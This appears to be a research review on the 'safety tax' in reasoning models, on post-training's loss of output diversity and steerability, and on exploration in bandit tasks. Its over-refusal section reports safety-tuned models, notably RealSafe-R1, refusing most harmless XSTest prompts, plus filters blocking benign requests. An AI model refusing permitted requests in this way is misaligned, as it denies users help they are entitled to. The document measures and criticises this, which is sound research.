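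DirectRefusal lowered the three models' accuracy by between 14.6 and 23.2 points. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost two questions, about one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues took this as the same trade-off on a smaller scale, with less safety gained and less accuracy lost. The LIMO32B results don't fit that reading, because with SafeChain that model lost eight points on GPQA and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly.

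They called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but noted that they had tried only SFT and that reinforcement learning might behave differently. They also did not train a model on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format, so the experiment cannot show whether the trade-off came from learning to refuse or from learning to write differently.

### What the one-line thought may have taught

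After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored 32.5% on average, below the 40.8% of the chat model it came from. The new training therefore did more harm than undoing the reasoning training, which alone should have lowered accuracy only to about 40.8%.

The most likely cause is the fixed thought. Over five epochs, the model saw 5,000 examples that taught it to think for only one short sentence. If it carried this habit over to geometry, it would think for a sentence and then guess. It might also have refused some of the problems outright, or the training might have damaged it more generally. Counting refusals and words of thought on MATH-500 would distinguish these explanations.

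An experiment in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, makes the first explanation more plausible. The researchers took open models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 and, without training them further, forced them to begin each response with an empty thought. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 50.5% to 99.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 36.4% to 99.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. DirectRefusal may have trained s1.1-32B to skip its thinking too, in which case that one change in behaviour produced both the safety gain and the collapse in accuracy.

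In a more controlled comparison, Jiang and colleagues built a second dataset by pairing SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, more than half of them harmless, with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that does not write out a long chain of thought. They then trained two DeepSeek models on each dataset.

| Model and training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Safe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untuned | 83.4% | 39.3% | 36.4% |
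| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4% | 14.5% | 95.2% |
| 7B, SafeChain | 83.6% | 39.6% | 53.4% |
| 8B, untuned | 86.6% | 40.4% | 46.6% |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0% | 17.4% | 98.1% |
| 8B, SafeChain | 83.2% | 40.5% | 62.3% |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both models lost more than half their score after training on the GPT-3.5 answers and lost nothing after training on the SafeChain answers. The prompts were identical, so the subject matter of the requests cannot explain the difference. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause, because GPT-3.5 also refused more firmly, as the last column suggests, and its style differs from DeepSeek's in other ways.

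A later study, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that the model lost more reasoning ability the more the safety data differed from its own writing style, and that rewriting the data to match that style recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### Studies that found little or no loss

SafeChain's developers reported that their data preserved reasoning, and two more groups soon said much the same of theirs.

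In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 reason through harmful requests with the relevant policy in view. They had GPT-4o score the roughly 41,000 results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, kept only those with top marks on all three, and selected a varied set of 1,000 from these. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk while thinking, and kept 15,000 of the resulting refusals.

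The table sets these runs beside Huang's. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters.

| Safety data | Examples | Learning rate, epochs | Model sizes | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 1,000, all harmful | 0.00005, 5 | 32B | −30.9 points |
| SafeChain sample | 1,000, all harmful | 0.00005, 5 | 32B | −7.1 |
| SafeChain, full | 40,000, 55% harmless | 0.00001, 2 | 7B and 8B | +4.6 and +5.8 |
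| STAR-1 | 1,000, all harmful | 0.00001, 5 | 1.5B to 32B | −3.0 to +1.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000, all harmful | 0.000005, 1 | 1.5B to 32B | −1.9 to +1.2 |

The RealSafe-R1 row leaves out TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues included it in their average, and their scores on it rose at every size, by 3 to 8 points. With it included, their models seem to have lost nothing. On the four tests of mathematics, science and code alone, four of the five models got slightly worse, and scores on LiveCodeBench fell at every size. The losses are small, but the subtitle's phrase "Without compromising reasoning capability" slightly overstates the result.

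The SafeChain gains are even less certain, because the groups measured different starting scores for the same models. Before any safety training, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 in Jiang's test, 33.3% in Wang's and 50.6% in Zhang's. After training on SafeChain, it scored 43.3% in Jiang's test and 40.5% in Zhang's. These two scores are only about 3 points apart, but Jiang's team found a gain of 27 points and Zhang's team found a loss of 10.

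The decoding method probably caused much of this. Jiang's and Wang's teams used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token, and reasoning models decoded this way can get stuck repeating themselves. Zhang's team sampled several answers and averaged the scores, which is better practice with only 30 problems. In their results, SafeChain lowered the model's AIME score, while its MATH-500 score fell by about one point and its GPQA score rose by nearly two.

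Retests by other groups show somewhat larger losses than the developers' own tests. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the full SafeChain set, average accuracy fell from 44.2% to 40.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 60.4% to 59.7% at 7 billion. In late 2026, Sun and colleagues retested STAR-1 while developing a rival method, SAVeR². They measured losses of 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, compared with the 1.2, 3.0 and 1.4 points Wang's team had measured.

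Sun's tests also bear on the question Huang left open about reinforcement learning. Training the same three models with GRPO and a single reward for safe responses lowered accuracy by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points. Accuracy therefore drops by a few points with reinforcement learning too, but far less than it did with DirectRefusal.

Huang's results conflict with the others less than they appear to. All three developers of low-loss data trained models from DeepSeek's R1 family on data written by a model from that family. Huang's only run with the same match, DeepSeek32B on SafeChain, lost one point. The larger SafeChain losses came from s1.1-32B and LIMO32B, which had learned to reason at length from only about 1,000 examples each. Another 1,000 examples in a different style could plausibly overwrite such limited training, especially at five times the learning rate. Repeating Huang's runs at the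 lower rate would test this.

An ablation by Wang and colleagues complicates the explanation of why DirectRefusal worked so well. When they removed the thoughts from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 79.2% of the time instead of 93.3%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 54.1% instead of 90.3%. These drops would be unexpected if short thinking always produced safety. However, leaving out the thought differs from teaching a one-line thought, because a model trained on answers alone may still think at length when tested, without having been shown how to think about a harmful request.

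These results give little support to the claim that larger models lose more from safety training. STAR-1's 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points in Wang's tests, and the RealSafe-R1 changes show no trend with size. In Sun's retest of STAR-1, however, the loss grew with size across three models. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

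### Reasoning training that erodes safety

Huang's first table also shows an effect in the opposite direction, as large as the tax. Reasoning training raised harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety data was added. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) report similar declines in both harmlessness and helpfulness across DeepSeek, Qwen and LLaMA models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting the models to think less reduced these declines.

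Some comparisons exaggerate the loss of refusals. Huang and colleagues compared all three of their reasoning models with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but according to Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been instruction-tuned. DeepSeek's model may therefore never have had the refusals that the comparison suggests it lost.

Thinking itself accounts for only part of the harm. Users can switch the chain of thought in Qwen3 models on or off without changing any parameters, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways. With it on, unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion, though the last increase could be due to chance. These increases of 2 to 9 points are much smaller than the 44-point increase for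 s1.1-32B, so SFT's changes to that model's parameters probably caused most of the damage.

The effect of reasoning training on safety may depend on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon, used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after reasoning training. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long solutions, but fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

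They also offered a proof that RLVR can leave safety alone. It starts from the KL-penalty optimum, which multiplies the probability of each response $r$ by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, where $g(r)$ is the chance that the response earns the reward. If $s(r)$ is the chance that it is safe, then training changes average safety by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

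A program that checks algebra gives zero reward to every reply to a request for a bomb recipe, so $w$ is the same for all of them. The covariance is therefore zero and, under the formula, safety does not change. The derivation is correct, but both it and the formula it starts from leave out interference through shared parameters.

The experiments are weaker than the averages suggest. Part of the 3.2-point fall came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had few refusals for RLVR to remove. Before RLVR, it gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts from BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets. The most important comparison starts from a chat model that already refuses. Cho and colleagues tested one with 32 billion parameters, and the harmful answers reported below are again from BeaverTails.

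| Model | Harmful answers | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| + RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| + SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| + SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RLVR model stayed much safer than the SFT models, but its reasoning barely improved. It solved only three more problems on MATH-500 and one more on AIME24. Its share of harmful answers still rose by almost six points on this set, though it changed little on the other four. A fair test would train models with each method until their reasoning improved by the same amount.

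Models that did improve provide some support. RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. Latif's figures are similar for the Olmo 3 model that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench and rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate. Both models started without safety tuning, so these results show that RLVR need not make such a model more harmful. It is still uncertain whether a model that already refuses harmful requests would keep doing so after extensive RLVR.

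### Over-refusal

The standard test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. XSTest includes the unsafe prompts because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

On this test RealSafe-R1 pays heavily for its safety. Zhang and colleagues counted full refusals of the safe prompts before and after training:

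| | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.0% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| After | 72.0% | 88.8% | 35.6% | 23.6% | 18.8% |

They described this as a slight increase. The 32-billion-parameter model refused, for example, the prompt "How do I best execute a risky plan?" They suspected the cause was that the training data contained no harmless requests. SafeChain, in which most requests are harmless, had the opposite effect in their tests. The 8-billion-parameter model fully refused 0.4% of safe prompts, down from 6.8%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts barely changed, from 24.5% to 25.0%.

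Safety training can make a model over-refuse without weakening its reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 refused nearly nine in ten of the safe prompts, yet its MATH-500 score rose from 93.7% to 94.9% and its GPQA score from 47.9% to 49.3%. A mathematics benchmark alone would therefore not reveal the over-refusal. The damage from safety training also shrank as model size increased from 7 billion parameters, contrary to what critics say about larger models.

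Sun and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter models on the same three over-refusal benchmarks. OKTest resembles XSTest. FalseReject is newer and harder, with harmless prompts that look more convincingly harmful. R1-Act is another safety dataset for reasoning models.

| Training | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | FalseReject refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
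| Untuned | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 78.8% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 97.1% |

Safer models mostly refused more, but R1-Act was less safe than STAR-1 and also refused more, so the trade-off between safety and refusal is not fixed. Adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to the training data also improves the trade-off. Wang and colleagues mixed up to 915 such examples into STAR-1 and trained two models on the combined data. The share of XSTest's borderline prompts that the models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning improved by about a point.

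Over-refusal is easy to score. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of released models, two judge models agreed almost perfectly about which harmless prompts a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990), but their correlation was only 0.356 on borderline answers to harmful prompts. Safety measurements in studies of the "safety tax" are therefore less reliable than over-refusal measurements. Over-refusal rates still depend considerably on the choice of prompts. Several models in the audit refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts. Sun reports 61% for RealSafe-R1 on XSTest, while Zhang reports 88.8% at the same size.

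XSTest is nearly too easy for the 2026 frontier models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject prompts. Developers have evidently had more success teaching models to recognise the harmless prompts in XSTest than those in the newer FalseReject. Specialised tests are also appearing. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, plus 15 control prompts that a model should refuse.

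In released systems, a refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and changing the model's safety tuning would not remove that share.

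## Experiments that trace the loss of varied output through training

The safety-tax experiments measured accuracy but not variety. Researchers have measured variety after each stage of training and found that much of the loss can happen during SFT, before RLHF. Before these measurements, people who used OpenAI's models in 2022 had noticed that the answers were repetitive and blamed RLHF.

### The early dispute over RLHF

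*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the forum writer janus, described a loss of variety in the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there is no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its choices fairly evenly. When janus rewrote parts of the model's replies and let it continue, the text often returned to the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, changed little at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9.

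Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and found no such preference for 97. It argued that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

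Commenters objected to using next-token entropy as the measure. One recalled an anecdote from the original post about an OpenAI model that staff had accidentally over-trained to sound positive. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up describing a wedding party. Such a model can have high next-token entropy at every step even though its texts all tell the same story. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts by meaning.

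Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the variety of models' output after SFT and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which checks whether texts contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Models trained to follow general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, though the researchers suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

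A stronger KL penalty should in theory have kept the model closer to its more varied SFT version, but the summaries of each post became even more alike. These results are good evidence that RLHF narrowed this model on this task. They don't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because the comparison did not include the base model.

### One model family, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could start from the base model because Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line, and six "RL-Zero" models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data.

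The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instruction following, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt the researchers sampled 16 answers, using the same settings for every model, and removed any chain of thought. A separate network turned each answer into a vector $e_i$, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. For $K$ answers, semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

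$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If three answers had pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, $D$ would be 0.2. Sixteen copies of one answer would score zero. The base model averaged 0.32 across the tasks, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
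|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think line to its SFT data, 2.3 million solutions written by two other models. The Instruct line learned from a wider mix of sources, but its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That model had 38% of the original diversity, and the Instruct SFT stage raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning moves models toward the diversity of the target data, whether they start out more or less varied than that data.

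The starting point also helps explain why researchers have disagreed about which stage reduces diversity. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct model but only 4 from the Think model, which had little left before DPO. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found no collapse, and sometimes a gain, when it applied DPO or GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Meta had already post-trained that model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined each stage and found that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after SFT.

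Which training stage appears to narrow output most also depends on the measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the chat model Zephyr at three stages (the base model, after SFT and after DPO) and grouped the answers by shared words. It names DPO as the main cause of the narrowing because the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But the average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so by that measure the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount.

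The 93% for the RL-Zero models is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had changed little. The one trained on mathematics answered 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and it did not improve on algebra.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the chain of thought narrows the answers, by making the Think models respond without one. They concluded that this never restored diversity, which their scores support for most tasks but not for summaries. In summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality fell at the same time, with a judge model preferring the summary to a reference text in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

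### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

Some of the lost diversity, like some of the lost entropy in RLVR, comes from the model making fewer mistakes. To separate this from a loss of correct alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity across all 16 answers and across the correct ones alone. If diversity among correct answers falls as much as overall diversity, the model is giving a narrower range of correct answers, but if it hardly changes, training has mostly removed errors.

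On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, diversity over all answers fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.196 in the final Think model. Among correct answers it fell almost as far, from 0.333 to 0.187. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the drop on IFEval to reduced diversity among correct answers, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the short Python programs of MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming set. Their scores for the two final models imply higher shares, 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP, and they do not explain how they pooled the checkpoints. In both sets of figures, the share is higher on IFEval than on MBPP. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved only 14% of those problems in 16 tries, leaving few correct programs to compare.

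A model's output can really narrow without the model solving fewer problems. The next table shows the share of problems solved on the first try and within 16 tries.

| Task | Base | Instruct, final | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Algebra | 50% / 76% | 71% / 81% | 77% / 79% |
| MATH-Geometry | 21% / 50% | 43% / 63% | 51% / 60% |
| HumanEval | 2% / 14% | 81% / 98% | 88% / 96% |
| MBPP | 24% / 54% | 38% / 53% | 44% / 58% |
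| IFEval | 45% / 74% | 82% / 89% | 79% / 92% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% / 29% | 8% / 20% | 9% / 19% |

Both final models had lost more than 60% of the base model's diversity, but within 16 tries both solved more problems than the base model on four of the six tasks, and Think did so on a fifth. The clear exception is TruthfulQA, where both models more often settled on the misconception that a question invites. Compared with Instruct, Think seems to trade exploration for reliability. On algebra, geometry and HumanEval, Think leads on the first try and Instruct leads after 16, though only by two to four points.

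The loss of variety does more harm when users sample many answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 points to Think's, though Think had much less room to improve. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model without its chain of thought, which both solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

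In fiction, variety has value of its own. On a measure of how many distinct kinds of text a set contains, 16 stories from the base model scored 6.9, while 16 from either final model scored 2.6. The vocabulary became richer while the plots converged, as the commenter had warned in 2023. A judge model chose the final models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time, while the RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons. A final model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalize a model for repeating the same story across samples.

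### When the model cannot take the other side

The Think line lost the most diversity on tasks where people disagree. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, it lost 78% of the base model's diversity. But all of these measurements used prompts that left the choice of view to the model. A narrow default matters less if a user can get another view by asking, which depends on the model's steerability, or how faithfully it takes up a perspective or manner that the prompt asks for.

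In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also damages steerability. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each side of six values, and held back all questions about work and family from training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

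With SFT, the models chose the side they were trained toward on nearly all the held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They then became harder to steer. A model trained toward individualism increasingly gave the individualist answer even when told explicitly to answer as a collectivist. The models also became harder to steer on topics the training didn't cover. The same loss of steerability occurred with DPO and RLHF, where a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

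A model might fail in this way because it refuses the instruction or because it can no longer identify which answer fits. To test this, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same pairs of actions and asked only which one expressed the named value. The models' ability to do this, which they call recognition, declined at about the same rate as steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed at recognition. Outright refusal of the instruction explained only a small share of the steering failures.

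Dierking and colleagues then took the final Llama checkpoints, in which recognition and steerability had both fallen almost to zero, and briefly trained them on recognition questions for both sides. Both abilities rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. They warn that this does not prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, since the prompts for the two abilities are worded alike.

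Such a quick recovery suggests that training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. Alternatively, a model that sees many two-option questions with the same side always marked correct may learn to pick that side whatever the question asks, and it would then also fail a two-option recognition test. Consistent with this, some checkpoints still argued for the opposing side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its option. But that ability also declined with more training, so a multiple-choice habit cannot fully explain the loss.

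None of these models learned to refuse anything. Like the training in the experiment, safety tuning pushes a model consistently in one direction across many prompts, but developers usually mix it with data that rewards following unusual instructions or playing a role. Dierking and colleagues deliberately isolated the one-sided signal and do not claim that their results describe deployed models.

### Larger models

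The accuracy experiments give little support to critics who say that larger models lose more through training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) gives them more. The study compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of every story, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and the researchers calculated how spread out the labels were.

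The variety of stories increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in instruction-tuned models. The decrease also appeared when the models brainstormed ideas before writing. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models, and the variety of the Llama models' stories then stayed roughly the same across sizes. Springer and colleagues credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting the trend.

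They explain it by how well a model fits its training data. SFT teaches a model which topics, names and plots to choose as well as how to answer, and a larger model copies those choices more exactly. In their own training runs, models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied text, and adding examples reduced variety further. They also fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Since the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that narrow data causes narrow output.

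The evidence on scale is less firm. Developers may use different post-training for different model sizes, and Springer's team could not control for that in released models. In the models they trained themselves, SFT removed 17% of the base model's story diversity at 0.6 billion parameters, 22% at 1 billion and 20% at 2.5 billion, with no steady trend. These models were also much smaller than the sizes at which the released models differ most.

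Models may also become more like one another. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) as evidence that aligned models across many families and sizes give highly similar answers. If separately built models converge on the same answers, a user cannot recover the missing variety by consulting several of them.

### How much of this comes from safety data

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper about the different meanings of output diversity, notes that researchers widely attribute homogenization to training "driven by safety objectives". It cites Kirk and colleagues for this, among other works, but their study fits the claim poorly because the preferences in its main experiment came from people choosing the better summary of a Reddit post, not from judgments about safety.

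Other studies also use "alignment" or "safety" broadly. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked ten open models to associate words with colours and to judge how similar pairs of concepts are. Versions trained on human or AI preferences mostly showed less variation between simulated individuals than their base or instruction-tuned counterparts, though the Gemma models were a partial exception. Murthy et al. suggest a possible trade-off between this variation and safety "in terms of value alignment", but they compare whole stages of training, not safety tuning alone.

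Olmo 3 offers a rough check, because Latif and colleagues counted unsafe answers at several of the checkpoints whose diversity Karouzos and colleagues measured.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Diversity, relative to base | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 39.0% |
| Think, after SFT | 38% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 62% | 3.0% |
| Instruct, final | 34% | 3.9% |

The Instruct model after SFT is both the safest and the most varied of the three post-trained models. If safety tuning were the main cause of the narrowing, the safest model should be the least varied. This model was trained from the Think model in the row above, so one round of SFT made the same network both safer and more varied. The later stages removed almost half of that variety without making the model any safer. The data at each stage differed in many other ways, so safety examples may still have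 narrowed the model somewhat while broader data more than offset this.

There is good reason to suspect that refusal examples make a model's output less varied, because SFT reproduces the variety of its examples and refusals are among the most repetitive examples in any training set. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety data as varied, adversarial prompts paired with a few stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but...". Developers want the model to repeat these refusals when requests are harmful, but not when they are harmless. The paper reports that models fine-tuned on such data wrongly refuse some harmless requests. The contrast between RealSafe-R1 and SafeChain on XSTest suggests that how far refusals spread to harmless requests depends on how many such requests are in the training mixture.

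Refusing too often is one way a model can lose variety. Safety data might also make its stories or proofs more alike, but to find out, researchers would have to vary that data alone and measure the diversity of answers to harmless prompts. None of these studies did so. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a review of the wider problem, calls the question of how to make AI safe without homogenizing it "understudied".

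Two teams have built most of what is needed to test whether safety training makes output less varied, though for other purposes. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) trained models on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data to study how to reduce harm while preserving general performance. The mixtures ranged from 5,457 to 60,000 examples, so a test of diversity would have to correct for size. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired one set of harmful prompts with four kinds of safe reply: a single fixed refusal, a random choice from ten refusals, safe answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. It used them to study rebound, the tendency of a tuned model to slip back toward its earlier behaviour. Sampling 16 stories per prompt from each of those four models, and from a fifth trained on harmless requests, would show how much the safety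 examples reduce variety and whether better-written refusals would prevent the loss.

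## Tests of exploration in games, search and research work

The diversity measurements used prompts that gave models no feedback on their answers. Agents do get feedback, so a model that writes the same story sixteen times might still search well if it keeps track of which options it has not tried. To test whether models that write with little variety also explore poorly, researchers have to let them act, see the result and act again.

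### Bandit tasks

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among several "arms", each of which pays a random amount around an average the player doesn't know. A greedy player always pulls the arm with the highest average payout so far. If the best arm pays badly on its first pull, a greedy player may never go back to it.

A standard remedy is the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which gives little-tested arms a bonus. At turn $t$ it pulls the arm $a$ with the highest value of

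$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $C$ sets how much uncertainty counts.

Models of the GPT-4 generation tended to play greedily, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that they explored well only with careful prompting. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), Sasso, Conserva and colleagues tested a much smaller prompt change on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Gemini models. When told to maximise reward by pulling the best arm, the models often settled early on a poor one. They did better when told to maximise reward by finding out which arm was best. With the second prompt, GPT-4 roughly matched the standard algorithms on two-armed bandits, except when the arms' reward probabilities differed by only 0.2. The change in wording was too small to have taught GPT-4 to explore,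 so its greedy play was partly a default.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, studied how training affects that default. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on five-armed bandits, either by SFT on worked UCB calculations or by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 games of 300 turns. The last column counts games in which the player never pulled the best arm after turn 150.

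| Player | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Greedy choices | Gave up on best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 games |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 games |
| Qwen before bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | none |
| After SFT on UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 games |
| After reinforcement learning on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 games |
| After reinforcement learning to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 games |

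Training made the model both greedier and better at the task. Before training, it spent a third of its turns on arms that looked inferior. This was a kind of exploration, but most of it was wasted. Chen and colleagues warn that trained models are more prone to abandoning the best arm early. The table only modestly supports this. A difference of six games to none is suggestive, but four to none could easily be chance, and UCB also abandoned the best arm early in three games.

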